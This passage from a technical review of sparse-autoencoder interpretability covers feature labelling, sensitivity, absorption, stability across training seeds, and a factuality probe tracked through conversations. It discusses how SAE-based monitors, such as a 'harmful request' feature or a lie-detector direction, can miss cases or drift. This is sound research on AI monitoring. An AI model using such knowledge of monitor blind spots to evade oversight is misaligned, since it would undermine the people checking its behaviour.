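PRISM gives every feature five labels. If the feature has one meaning, the five should be nearly the same, so their average similarity serves as a polysemanticity score. One neuron in GPT-2 XL scored 0.38, and a person who read the same clusters rated their coherence at 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The five labels for one SAE feature of a Gemma model all referred to time and differed only in context, and both scores were high. In a study with seven participants and eight features, human ratings generally agreed with the scores. PRISM also found several distinct concepts for a GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had listed as possibly monosemantic.

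To check the labels, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write ten texts for each one and compared the feature's activations on these texts with those on 1,000 random texts. For GPT-2 XL neurons, the AUROC was 0.85 for the best of the five labels and 0.65 for the average label. An older method that writes one label per neuron scored 0.64.

The comparison between 0.85 and 0.64 is not quite fair, because PRISM had five attempts. With ten texts per label, the AUROC of a meaningless label would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.09, and the best of five such labels would average about 0.61. PRISM's best label, at 0.85, is still far above that, so PRISM finds at least one good description for these neurons. The average of 0.65 across all five labels suggests that many of the other descriptions are poor. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best label averaged 0.71 and all five averaged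 0.52, which is close to guessing.

PRISM did worse on SAE features. The best label averaged only 0.57 for GPT-2 Small and 0.54 for Gemma, no better than an existing single-label method. These figures may be too low, since the published formula gives no credit for ties and SAE features tie at zero on most texts. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed number of clusters is another weakness, since a feature with eight meanings still gets five labels. Using more clusters improved the best label but lowered the average, because it split up coherent groups of passages. All the passages come from the top 1 percent, so the labels don't explain weaker activations.

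### Whether the most active features are the clearest

An SAE's features differ greatly in how much they contribute to the reconstruction, but most evaluations give them equal weight. A few unclear features could therefore account for much of an explanation while hardly affecting the average score. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, measure a feature's contribution by its dominance, which is its share of all SAE activation on a token:

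$$\rho_i(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{f_i(\mathbf{x})}{\sum_j f_j(\mathbf{x})}$$

A feature's dominance on a token is its share of the total activation. If three features fire on a token at strengths 6, 3 and 1, their dominance is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A feature's mean dominance is the average over all tokens, including those on which it does not fire. In the SAEs studied, which had between about 4,000 and 131,000 features, the ten that fired most often typically supplied 7.8 percent of the activation, and in some SAEs more than 30 percent.

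Zhang and Wang also changed how to test a label. A common test asks a language model to guess from the label whether a feature fires on a text. Suppose a feature fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01 percent of tokens, but its label mentions only Socrates. A random sample of 100 tokens has a 99 percent chance of containing neither. The language model would then correctly guess "silent" every time, and the label would get a perfect score despite omitting Los Angeles.

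Their method, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), avoids this by comparing texts on which the feature has different activations. It works as follows:

1. Rank the features by mean dominance, leaving out those with fewer than 80 activating passages, and divide them into four equal groups.
2. Draw 20 features from each group.
3. For each feature, give its 20 strongest passages to a language model, which writes a one-sentence label. Those passages play no further part.
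4. Sort the feature's other passages into high, medium and low activation.
5. Take one passage from each of the three levels, show them to a language model in an unknown order along with the label, and ask it to rank them by activation. Repeat this 20 times.
6. Score the feature by the share of rankings that are exactly right, then compare the four dominance groups.

Random guessing would get one ranking in six right. Dominance determines which features to test and how to group the results, but it is not part of a feature's score.

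The ranking task checks labels at different activation strengths, which a yes-or-no test cannot do. Zhang and Wang confirmed this with 80 artificial features. For each feature, they wrote a correct label and one that swapped high and medium activation. DAME scored the correct label higher for all 80 features, while none of the yes-or-no tests did so for more than 22.

Across more than 600 SAEs, mostly trained on small models, the most dominant quarter of features scored 61.8 percent on average and the other three quarters 64.1 percent. The dominant features scored lower in about 65 percent of the SAEs. The gap was statistically significant for five of the seven SAE designs, and it remained after Zhang and Wang allowed longer labels and compared features that fire about equally often. In a check on six SAEs, the gap remained when they replaced the small language model that wrote and tested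 the labels with the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol.

The finding is worth taking seriously, but the gap of 2.3 points is small and may not hold for larger models. The dominant quarter scored lower in 75 percent of the SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, but in only 42 percent of those for Qwen3 8B, 50 percent for Qwen3 14B and 42 percent for Qwen3 32B. If dominance made no difference, the dominant quarter would score lower in about half of the SAEs, so the Qwen3 results give no sign of a general gap.

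It is also unclear how much DAME reveals about polysemanticity. A feature that responds to only one concept could still score poorly if its strength varies with something a 15-word label leaves out, such as the position of a word in the sentence. Zhang and Wang accept that predicting activations from a label does not show how many concepts a feature responds to.

They therefore trained SAEs on artificial activations built from 128 known concepts, so that no language model had to judge anything. In 71 of 105 SAEs, the dominant features were significantly less closely tied to a single concept than the other features were. In a related test on 210 SAEs, they matched each feature to its closest concept and measured how reliably that concept was present when the feature fired, corrected for how common the concept was. A score of 1 means the feature never fires without the concept, and 0 means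 the two are unrelated. The dominant quarter averaged about 0.09 and the rest about 0.10 to 0.11. The direction of this difference agrees with DAME, but scores this close to zero suggest that the artificial SAEs recovered few clean features, so it is doubtful that they model real SAEs well.

Despite these doubts, anyone who relies on the few features that fire most should test them separately, because an average over all features is weak evidence about those few.

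### Features that stay silent

None of these methods counts the relevant texts on which a feature fails to fire. Researchers would have to find those texts without using the feature. Even then, as Templeton and colleagues point out, the feature may represent something narrower than its label, in which case it should not fire on some of them.

Tian and colleagues avoid both problems by leaving out the label. They start with 15 passages on which a feature fires, each cut to about ten tokens on either side of the firing. Ten contain the strongest firings in a sample of 2 million tokens, and the other five are drawn at random, with stronger firings more likely to be chosen. GPT-4.1-mini reads the 15 passages, with the tokens that fire the feature marked, and writes ten new ones that keep what the examples have in common and vary as much as they do. Sensitivity is the fraction of new passages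 on which the feature fires. When GPT-4.1-mini was also given a written description, the feature was less likely to fire on the new passages, apparently because the descriptions were often too general.

The main test used an SAE with about a million features, trained on layer 12 of Google's Gemma 2 2B. Most of the 2,061 features evaluated scored well. But of the 1,347 with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6 percent) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (2 percent) had 0.2 or less. Chance probably doesn't explain most of these low sensitivities, because a feature that fires on 90 percent of similar texts would fire on five or fewer out of ten only about once in 600 tests. Interpretability and sensitivity were only weakly correlated, at 0.24, so interpretability scores are a poor guide to whether a feature misses cases.

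To check whether the failures were due to bad imitations by GPT-4.1-mini, human annotators compared single passages with a feature's real examples without knowing where the passages came from. They judged 79 percent of the 62 generated passages that had failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from the real examples, compared with 83 percent of passages that did activate it. They called one of the 62 "unrelated". The imitations were good by human standards, though a feature may depend on a detail that people don't notice. Eight interpretable features never fired on the new passages. For three of them, this may be because the passages opened with the relevant words, with no text before them.

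The selection of features probably matters more. Tian and colleagues excluded features that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples. They also excluded any feature that failed to fire on more than 10 percent of its own shortened examples, because its failure to fire on new short passages would be uninformative. This second filter removed 79 percent of the remaining features in the million-feature SAEs and 51 percent in those with about 65,000. The features that passed are likely to be simpler ones that depend on a few nearby words. In a separate set of 112 smaller SAEs, the same filter raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98. The test is least informative about features that need a long context, which might include a feature for a harmful plan spread over several messages.

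Sensitivity also fell as SAEs got larger. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million, and the decline remained after Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often features fire. They report the same trend in seven SAE designs, including one intended to prevent problems that arise in large SAEs. In the smaller SAEs, however, the size of the decline depends heavily on the filter. Before filtering, the average for Gemma 2 2B fell from 0.92 with 4,000 features to about 0.83 with 65,000, but after filtering it fell only from 0.984 to about 0.98.

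A feature can score high on this kind of sensitivity without covering the concept it is named for. A feature labelled "harmful request" might fire only on requests about drugs. Its examples and the imitations of them would then all be about drugs, so it could score a perfect 1.0 while missing every request for malware. A high score therefore shows only that a feature responds reliably to texts like those it already fires on, though a low score is good evidence that it misses cases.

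### Absorption and splitting

A feature can miss part of its concept even when the model represents the whole concept clearly. In feature absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, a general feature stops firing on cases where the SAE has a more specific feature. Tian and colleagues give the example of a "math" feature that does not fire on algebra because an "algebra" feature fires instead.

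The SAE's training objective causes this because it penalizes the total strength of the features that fire. Suppose the model represents mathematics along a direction $\mathbf{m}$ and algebra along a perpendicular direction $\mathbf{a}$, both of length 1. A geometry text has the activation $\mathbf{m}$. An algebra text is also about mathematics, so its activation is $\mathbf{m}+\mathbf{a}$.

The natural solution is an SAE with one feature for $\mathbf{m}$ and one for $\mathbf{a}$. Both fire at strength 1 on the algebra text, and the penalty is $2\lambda$. But if the algebra feature instead has the combined direction $(\mathbf{m}+\mathbf{a})/\sqrt{2}$, it can reconstruct the algebra text by itself, firing at strength $\sqrt{2}$, and the penalty drops to about $1.41\lambda$. The reconstruction is perfect either way and nothing changes for the geometry text, so training favours the second solution.

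In that solution, the math feature must not fire on algebra. The encoder can achieve this with the weights $\mathbf{m}-\mathbf{a}$, which give a signal of 1 on the geometry text and 1 − 1 = 0 on the algebra text. If 300 of 1,000 mathematical texts were about algebra, the feature would fire on only the other 700. It would have perfect precision and a sensitivity of 0.70, but its list of firings would not show the 300 texts it missed. A probe with the weights $\mathbf{m}$ would detect all 1,000 texts, because $\mathbf{m}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ equals 1 for each of them.

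So a concept can be present in the model's activations even when its SAE feature does not fire. A feature can also be related to a concept without being highly sensitive to it, since the math feature's decoder direction in this example is exactly $\mathbf{m}$. A monitor that checks only whether the feature fires would still miss the cases where the concept is present but the feature is inactive.

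Tian and colleagues' test may miss absorption of this kind. The math feature's examples would contain no algebra, so a language model imitating them closely would write little or none. Researchers can find the gap only if they already suspect that algebra is worth testing. For a "harmful request" feature, the absorbed cases might be a well-known type of attack that has its own SAE feature, and the "harmful request" feature could then miss a user's attack even if the user wasn't trying to evade anything.

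Feature splitting takes this further. A concept that has one feature in a small SAE may have several in a larger one, each for a narrower version of the concept. If the SAE in the example had a combined feature for every branch of mathematics, the general feature would never fire. Each branch feature could be precise and fire reliably on its own branch, but none would detect mathematics well. Templeton and colleagues suspected something similar about their feature for errors in code. They had not shown that it covers all errors, and they thought that many other features probably represent different kinds.

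Splitting would make the features of larger SAEs rarer. Paulo and colleagues found that about 30 percent of the features in an SAE with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B fired no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens of web text, compared with about 10 percent in an SAE with 16,000 features. They suggest that the larger SAE had learned more features specific to its training data, which would also make its features rarer, so the counts alone cannot confirm splitting.

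A concept may also be divided by context instead of subject. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding: two features have nearly the same decoder direction but fire in different places. In an SAE for the small model Pythia-160M, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, but in a sample of Wikipedia text the first fired 316 times, the second 57 times, and both together only 7 times. Adding either direction to the model's activations made the word "aim" more likely after phrases such as "The committee's primary". The two features therefore have similar effects although they fire in different contexts. Among pairs of features with similar decoder directions, an average of 21.5 percent fired in largely separate places. (Unrelated pairs do so far more often, about 80 percent of the time, so separate firing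 is evidence of sharding only when the directions match.)

When a concept is spread over several features, a monitor can raise an alarm if any of them fires. Tian and colleagues suggest testing the sensitivity of groups of features like this but have not yet done so. A group would catch many of the cases that a single feature misses, but each added feature also adds false alarms. If ten features each fire on 0.1 percent of harmless texts, and rarely on the same ones, the group flags about 1 percent of those texts.

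## Whether a feature reappears when the analysis is repeated

To test run-to-run stability, researchers retrain the SAE on the same language model and text, changing only the random seed that sets its starting weights. The features that missed Serbian sentences or algebra were instead held fixed while their inputs changed.

Stability matters because an SAE feature is supposed to reveal something about the model. If the model represents harmful requests along one direction, every well-trained SAE should find that direction. If only one SAE in ten finds it, the feature may depend more on the SAE's starting weights than on the model.

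### Two SAEs with few features in common

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same layer of the small model Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Each SAE had about 33,000 features. SAE features come in no particular order, so the researchers paired them using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They did this once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

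By this definition, the two SAEs shared 42 percent of their features. Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30 percent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that the share is often below half.

Training more SAEs only slightly reduced the share of features without a counterpart. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, and about 35 percent of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline in this share significantly better than one that keeps falling towards zero.

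The unshared features, called orphans, had lower interpretability scores on average, but many were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 for interpretability. The feature's partner in the other SAE fired on characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was 0.10. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE might never have found the first feature. Orphans like this one are evidence that a feature can respond to a real pattern in the text without reappearing, although the scoring method is lenient towards broad labels.

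### Averaging the similarity of paired features

A count of shared features depends on the threshold. Song and colleagues' average similarity of paired directions, called the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), does not. An SAE's dictionary is its full list of decoder directions. For two dictionaries of $F$ directions, $\mathbf{d}_1,\dots,\mathbf{d}_F$ and $\mathbf{d}'_1,\dots,\mathbf{d}'_F$, the score is

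$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{F}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\frac{|\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}'_{\pi(i)}|}{\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{d}'_{\pi(i)}\rVert}$$

where $\pi$ is a one-to-one pairing and the maximum is over all such pairings. The absolute value means that two directions pointing exactly opposite ways count as a perfect match.

Suppose one SAE has learned the two axes of a plane, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has learned the same axes rotated by about 37 degrees, (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). Pairing each axis with its rotated version gives similarities of 0.8 and 0.8. The other pairing gives 0.6 and 0.6, so the PW-MCC is 0.8.

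Yet both pairs of directions span the same plane. A text with the activation (1, 1) has a strength of 1 on each of the first SAE's features, so it seems to be an equal mixture of two things. In the second SAE the strengths are 1.4 and 0.2, so the same text seems to be mostly about one thing. Both SAEs reconstruct the activation exactly. The score of 0.8 reflects a real difference, but only in how the SAEs divide up the plane.

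The score can also fall when every feature is correct. In another invented case, a model represents two concepts, A and B, along perpendicular directions, and each SAE learns three features. One SAE learns two copies of A and one of B, and the other learns one of A and two of B. The best pairing matches A with A, B with B, and the leftover A with the leftover B. The similarities are 1, 1 and 0, so the PW-MCC is 0.67.

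Song and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data built from 80 known directions, with eight present at a time. Each SAE had 160 features, twice as many as necessary. An SAE scored 0.95 against the true directions, but two SAEs scored only 0.77 against each other by the same formula. When the SAEs had too few features (80 for 800 true directions), the scores were 0.75 and 0.60. Low agreement between runs can therefore mean that an SAE has too many features or too few, and nobody knows how many directions a real language model uses.

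### When sparsity leaves only one answer

Sparsity can favour one pair of axes in the example of the plane, which by itself favoured neither. If every text contains only one of the two concepts, every activation lies on one of the original axes. An SAE limited to one feature per text can then reconstruct the activations exactly only if its directions lie on those axes, because neither rotated direction can produce (1, 0) by itself.

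Song and colleagues extend this reasoning to large dictionaries using a theorem that Hillar and Sommer published in 2015. It requires that no two different combinations of at most $k$ features add up to the same activation. If $\mathbf{D}$ is the dictionary written as a matrix and $\mathbf{f}$ and $\mathbf{f}'$ are lists of strengths with at most $k$ non-zero entries, this condition is

$$\mathbf{D}\mathbf{f}=\mathbf{D}\mathbf{f}' \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbf{f}=\mathbf{f}'$$

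The condition, called the spark condition, holds exactly when every set of $2k$ directions in the dictionary is linearly independent, meaning that no direction in the set is a weighted sum of the others.

The argument applies to TopK SAEs, which keep the $k$ strongest features on each token and set the rest to zero, with no penalty on strength. Two TopK SAEs must have identical dictionaries, apart from order and scale, if both reconstruct every activation perfectly, their encoders can recover any combination of $k$ features from its sum, and the data contain enough different combinations.

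The theorem's guarantee assumes $k\binom{F}{k}^2$ activations, where $\binom{F}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ features out of $F$. With $k = 3$, that is about 940,000 activations for 16 features and about $1.6\times10^{24}$ for 16,384 features. Fewer might be enough, but Song and colleagues acknowledge that researchers cannot verify this assumption for real activations, and they treat high agreement on language models as evidence of uniqueness rather than proof. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes two other proofs that SAEs recover the true features, and both also require the features to be sparse enough.

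Their simplest experiment used 16 random directions in eight dimensions, with three present at a time. TopK SAEs recovered the true directions with a score of 0.97, while ordinary SAEs with a penalty on strength scored 0.63. A score of 0.63 is close to chance, because two unrelated sets of 16 random directions in so few dimensions would score roughly 0.6. The researchers helped the TopK SAEs by giving them the correct number of features and the correct $k$, which no one knows for a real model.

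On activations from Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues' best TopK SAEs, with 16,384 features, reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80. This can't be compared directly with the 42 percent of features that Paulo and Belrose's SAEs shared, because PW-MCC is an average similarity of decoder directions, while the 42 percent is the share of features that pass a threshold for both encoder and decoder. The SAEs also differed in size and were trained on activations from different parts of the model, and Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement.

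Similarity also differed greatly between common and rare features, which the average doesn't show. The 33 features that fired most often had a mean similarity of 0.96 to their partners, while the 127 that fired least often had a mean of 0.51. A feature for harmful requests would presumably fire rarely on ordinary text, so it could be among the less stable features even in an SAE with a good overall score.

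Features with similar directions usually had similar labels. A language model rated how similar the labels of paired features were from 1 to 10, and the average was 8.3 for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 and 1.7 for pairs below about 0.11.

Song and colleagues warn that a stable dictionary can still produce plausible explanations that misdescribe the model. For example, repeated runs could all find the earlier "math" feature that does not activate on algebra, because the training objective rewards that solution. A feature can therefore reappear across runs without representing the concept in its label.

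### How often a single feature comes back

PW-MCC describes a whole dictionary, but a researcher who wants to use one feature needs to know about that feature. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimate its reappearance probability. They compare one SAE with $N$ others, trained from different seeds, and calculate

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_j\,\cos\!\left(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}^{(r)}_j\right)\ge 0.7\right]$$

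Here $\mathbf{d}^{(r)}_j$ is direction $j$ in SAE $r$, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A feature with a close counterpart in 76 of 95 other SAEs has a reappearance probability of 0.80.

Several features can share a counterpart, so extra copies don't lower the score. In the invented case with two copies of A or B, every feature would score 1. The threshold is also fairly loose, since a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees. In the example of the plane, both axes would count as having reappeared, although the two SAEs represent the text at (1, 1) quite differently.

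Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, of which 64 fire on each token. On average, a feature had a probability of about 0.75 of reappearing in another run, but few features were near that average. About half were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and 8 to 10 percent were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5 percent. Longer training reduced the unstable share at first, but it levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens.

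Removing stable features made the reconstruction much worse, whereas removing unstable ones hardly changed it. This was true even though the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features fire less often (on 0.18 percent of tokens, compared with 0.44 percent). The model's predictions of the next token followed the same pattern when the researchers fed the altered reconstructions back into it.

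The two groups also had different kinds of labels. Typical unstable features fired on words starting with "Tor" or containing "cran", while typical stable ones fired on phrases of purpose such as "so as to" or on words about peace and calmness. "Substring" appeared in 39 percent of the labels for unstable features and 11 percent of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 percent and 32 percent, respectively. GPT-5, given only the labels, sorted 100 features into the two groups with 88 percent accuracy.

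Unstable features are not always trivial. SAE training reduces the average reconstruction error, so every run heavily favors features that are common and strong. A rare concept contributes little to that average, even if it is important for safety, so a run can miss it.

Researchers disagree about which SAE designs are most stable. The table compares PW-MCC scores from Song and colleagues with the shares of stable and unstable features in GPT-2 from Gerasimov and colleagues, for SAEs in which about 60 features fire on each token.

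| SAE design | PW-MCC, Pythia-160M | PW-MCC, Gemma 2 2B | Stable, GPT-2 | Unstable, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 | 52% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (each feature learns its own firing threshold) | 0.50 | 0.74 | 62% | 3.4% |
| ReLU with a penalty on strength | 0.47 | 0.57 | 81% | 0.3% |

Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between runs with the ReLU design than with TopK, the reverse of Song and colleagues' result. The difference may arise because Song and colleagues' ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs for Pythia-160M contained many features that almost never fired, and these rarely matched anything in another run. In GPT-2, the ReLU SAE was more stable but explained less of the variance in the activations, 83 percent compared with 89 percent for the TopK SAE.

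Even within one design, feature stability depends heavily on the training settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs from three seeds on Pythia-70M, an even smaller model. With 64 features firing per token, 64 percent of the features in one SAE had a match in both of the others. With 128 firing, 56 percent did, and with 256 only 3 percent. Most features in the last case never fired, but even among those that did, only about 16 percent were stable. It would therefore be wrong to quote a stability figure without its training settings, as if it were a property of SAEs in general or of the language model.

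Most of these figures are probably too high as well. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all trained every SAE on the same data in the same order, which makes the results easier to match. Shuffling the data could lower the agreement further.

### Different features in the same subspace

When a feature fails to reappear, the new SAE may have missed that part of the activation space, or it may have divided it differently, like the rotated axes. Gerasimov and colleagues present evidence for the second explanation. They found the main directions along which the unstable features of one SAE vary, and those directions accounted for the unstable features of other SAEs almost as well as for the original ones. This suggests that each run finds different unstable features within much the same subspace.

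However, that subspace is large. By one measure of dimension, the unstable features filled 59 to 65 percent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80 percent for equally large groups of stable features. A subspace of more than 450 dimensions is too broad to identify a particular concept, so the result does not mean researchers can recover each missing feature from its neighbours.

Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data to show more clearly how the mechanism could work. They placed 80 random directions in a 32-dimensional space and another 20 in a single plane, then made each activation the sum of eight of the 100 directions. SAEs found the 80 ordinary directions in nearly every run, but the features they learned for the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. The spark condition explains why, since any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent and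 many different combinations therefore add up to the same activation. All 20 directions existed in the data, so an SAE's failure to find a stable feature does not prove that no concept exists. The researchers add that other mechanisms may cause some of the instability in real models.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, give a reason to expect such regions in language models. They found that Llama 3.1 8B represents concepts such as colour, temperature and the days of the week along curves and surfaces. In a simplified version, hues lie on a circle in a plane. One SAE might learn three features centred on red, green and blue, and another might learn yellow, cyan and magenta. Each set can reconstruct every hue from at most two features. But each feature is 60 degrees from the nearest feature in the other set, a cosine of 0.5, so none would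 count as having reappeared. Bhalla and colleagues consider both sets equally valid and recommend looking for groups of features that cover a shape together.

If many directions crowd into one region, a match between two SAEs might be an accident, because some direction in the second SAE will be close enough to pass the threshold. Lim and colleagues tested this by comparing when the matched features fire. For features with a match in every run, the median correlation between the activations of matched features was 0.90, while the second-closest direction in the other SAE had a correlation of 0.03 or less. So these matches were genuine, and they were closest in the most crowded regions. This fits Gerasimov and colleagues' account of unstable features, since Lim and colleagues looked only at features that reappeared.

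The researchers also found a way to predict a feature's stability without training several SAEs. Six measurements from a single run separated stable from unstable features with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for firing frequency alone. The best single predictor was a feature's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Features in crowded regions were more stable, although the researchers had expected the reverse because a crowded region should leave more freedom to rotate. A predictor fitted on Pythia-70M had an AUROC of 0.41 on GPT-2, which is worse than guessing, but rescaling the measurements for GPT-2 raised it to 0.77.

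Two features can fire together and still affect the model differently, as Lim and colleagues acknowledge. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore recommends reporting how many matched pairs pass a test of their effect on the model's output, as well as how many have similar directions. In DINOv2, a vision model, a larger share of pairs passed in layer 11 than in layer 6.

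Gerasimov and colleagues used their results to build a more stable SAE. They pooled the features of several SAEs and removed near-duplicates. They then started a new SAE from the features that reappeared most often and trained it briefly. It reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. But during training, some of its features drifted towards directions that reappear less often, which suggests that such directions help the reconstruction.

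### Canonical units or a useful decomposition

Some researchers hoped that SAEs would find the basic units in which a model computes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (the units cannot be divided further). Changing the seed tests only uniqueness. Leask and colleagues tested the other two properties by comparing SAEs of different sizes.

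To test completeness, researchers added features from a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 features, one at a time, to an SAE with 768. If the reconstruction improved, the smaller SAE had been missing that information. Reconstruction tended to improve when the added feature's closest counterpart in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity below 0.7. There were 657 features below that threshold, including one for the phrase "make sure".

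They then trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a large SAE to see whether those directions were sums of simpler parts. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73 percent of the time. The parts accounted for only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so the breakdown was far from complete, but it is hard to reconcile with the features being atomic.

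The size of an SAE affects which features it learns because training rewards sparsity. Leask and colleagues imagine a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine, one for each combination, and use only one for the same square. Retraining each SAE from different seeds might reproduce its features perfectly, but this would not show which set, if either, matches the units the model uses.

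Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a pragmatically useful decomposition of the activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses. Song and colleagues reply that SAEs can achieve high stability, and that even a pragmatic decomposition is more useful if its parts are stable. They argue that anyone who bases a safety claim on SAE features should measure how stable those features are.

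The evidence favours Paulo and Belrose on uniqueness. An average similarity of 0.80 is well below what a unique dictionary would give, and Leask and colleagues' objections would hold even if it were 1. But the features are not arbitrary, since about half of those in GPT-2 reappeared in at least 95 percent of runs. Monitoring does not require canonical units, because two SAEs could contain different "harmful request" features that both detect harmful requests well.

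### Identical dictionaries that fire differently

Most of the scores so far compare feature directions, but a monitor reacts to when features fire. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) call an SAE identifiable only if independent training runs produce nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same activation strengths on each input, apart from the order and sign of the features. They prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable activation strengths.

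The example of the plane shows how this can happen. Suppose two SAEs have the same four directions, the original axes and the rotated ones, so their PW-MCC is 1. For a text at (1, 1), one encoder might fire the original axes at strengths 1 and 1, while the other fires the rotated axes at 1.4 and 0.2. The reconstructions are equally good, but no feature fires in both SAEs. A monitor on the first original axis would therefore raise an alarm with only one of the encoders.

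Nelson and colleagues also prove that this cannot happen, beyond small differences, under certain conditions. The main condition is that the directions that fire on any two texts, taken together, are nearly perpendicular. Unlike the spark condition, this is one that researchers can estimate from the combinations an SAE actually uses. The reconstruction error must also be small, and the data must contain a wide enough variety of combinations. After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues checked the proof by computer, found that one assumption about this variety was too weak, and replaced it with a stronger one.

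They measured both kinds of stability in TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M with 4,096 features, 40 of which fire on each token. The average similarity of paired directions was 0.81, close to Song and colleagues' figure. But the number of features that fired in both SAEs was only 0.40 times the number that fired in at least one, which corresponds to about 23 of the 40 features being the same.

Nelson and colleagues tried three changes, each added to the previous ones. Allowing features to have negative strengths raised the overlap to 0.63, or about 31 of 40 features. A penalty that pushed the directions towards perpendicular then lowered it to 0.53. A more powerful encoder lowered it to 0.38, although that SAE had the smallest reconstruction error. The penalty increased the overlap in DINOv2 from 0.52 to 0.59, but in the language model the improvement came from negative strengths, not from the condition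 in the theorem. The researchers suspect that the remaining gap is mostly a training problem.

The overlap of 0.40 that Nelson and colleagues found doesn't necessarily contradict the correlation of 0.90 that Lim and colleagues found. Lim and colleagues measured only features that had reappeared in every run, while Nelson and colleagues included badly matched features and gave weak firings the same weight as strong ones. A researcher who retrains an SAE and finds the old "harmful request" direction in it has good reason to expect the feature to behave similarly. They still need to retest the alarm threshold, because the new encoder may fire that feature on different texts.

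## Features whose meaning changes with the surrounding context

Earlier messages in a conversation can change which texts make a feature fire, even when the model, the direction and the alarm threshold stay fixed. Retraining an SAE can have a similar effect. Researchers had to switch corpora to notice that neuron 221 in BERT seemed to mean one thing on Quora and another in novels, whereas a context-dependent feature can change its apparent meaning within a single chat.

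The most direct evidence is from Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who tracked a "factuality" direction in Gemma 3 27B through several conversations. A direction that separates true answers from false ones could serve as a lie detector, provided it still separates them in a long conversation.

### Fitting and scoring the direction

The researchers used yes-or-no questions, balanced so that "yes" and "no" were correct equally often. A language model wrote the questions and then rewrote each one to reverse the correct answer, and the researchers filtered the results by hand. Generic questions cover basic science, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and simple facts about the model, such as whether it is a large language model. Other sets cover the topic of one conversation, such as whether the model experiences qualia (subjective conscious experiences).

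Gemma reads every question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and the researchers record its activation $\mathbf{x}$ at the answer word. This lets them compare the true and false answers to the same question, whichever one Gemma would have given. A logistic regression on 90 percent of the generic questions finds weights $\mathbf{w}$ and an offset $b$ that give true answers high scores and false answers low ones. The other 10 percent serve as a check. If $\phi(q,a)=\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b$ is the score of answer $a$ to question $q$, and $a^+$ and $a^-$ are the true and false answers, the margin for a set of questions is

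$$\text{margin}=\sum_{q}\left[\phi(q,a^+)-\phi(q,a^-)\right]$$

Suppose the true answer to a question scores 3 along the direction at the start of a chat and the false answer scores −2, a margin of 5. If the scores later become −1 and 2, the margin is −3, and the false answer now scores higher than the true one.

Because the margin is a sum, a negative value doesn't mean that every question has flipped. The margin also stays the same when both answers' scores shift equally. If both scores fell by 4, the margin would still be 5, but a monitor with its threshold at zero would now classify both answers as false.

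### Opposite day

In a preliminary test, the researchers gave Gemma a short scripted chat in which the user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two example questions follow, with replies stating that the Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica and that the Earth is larger than the sun.

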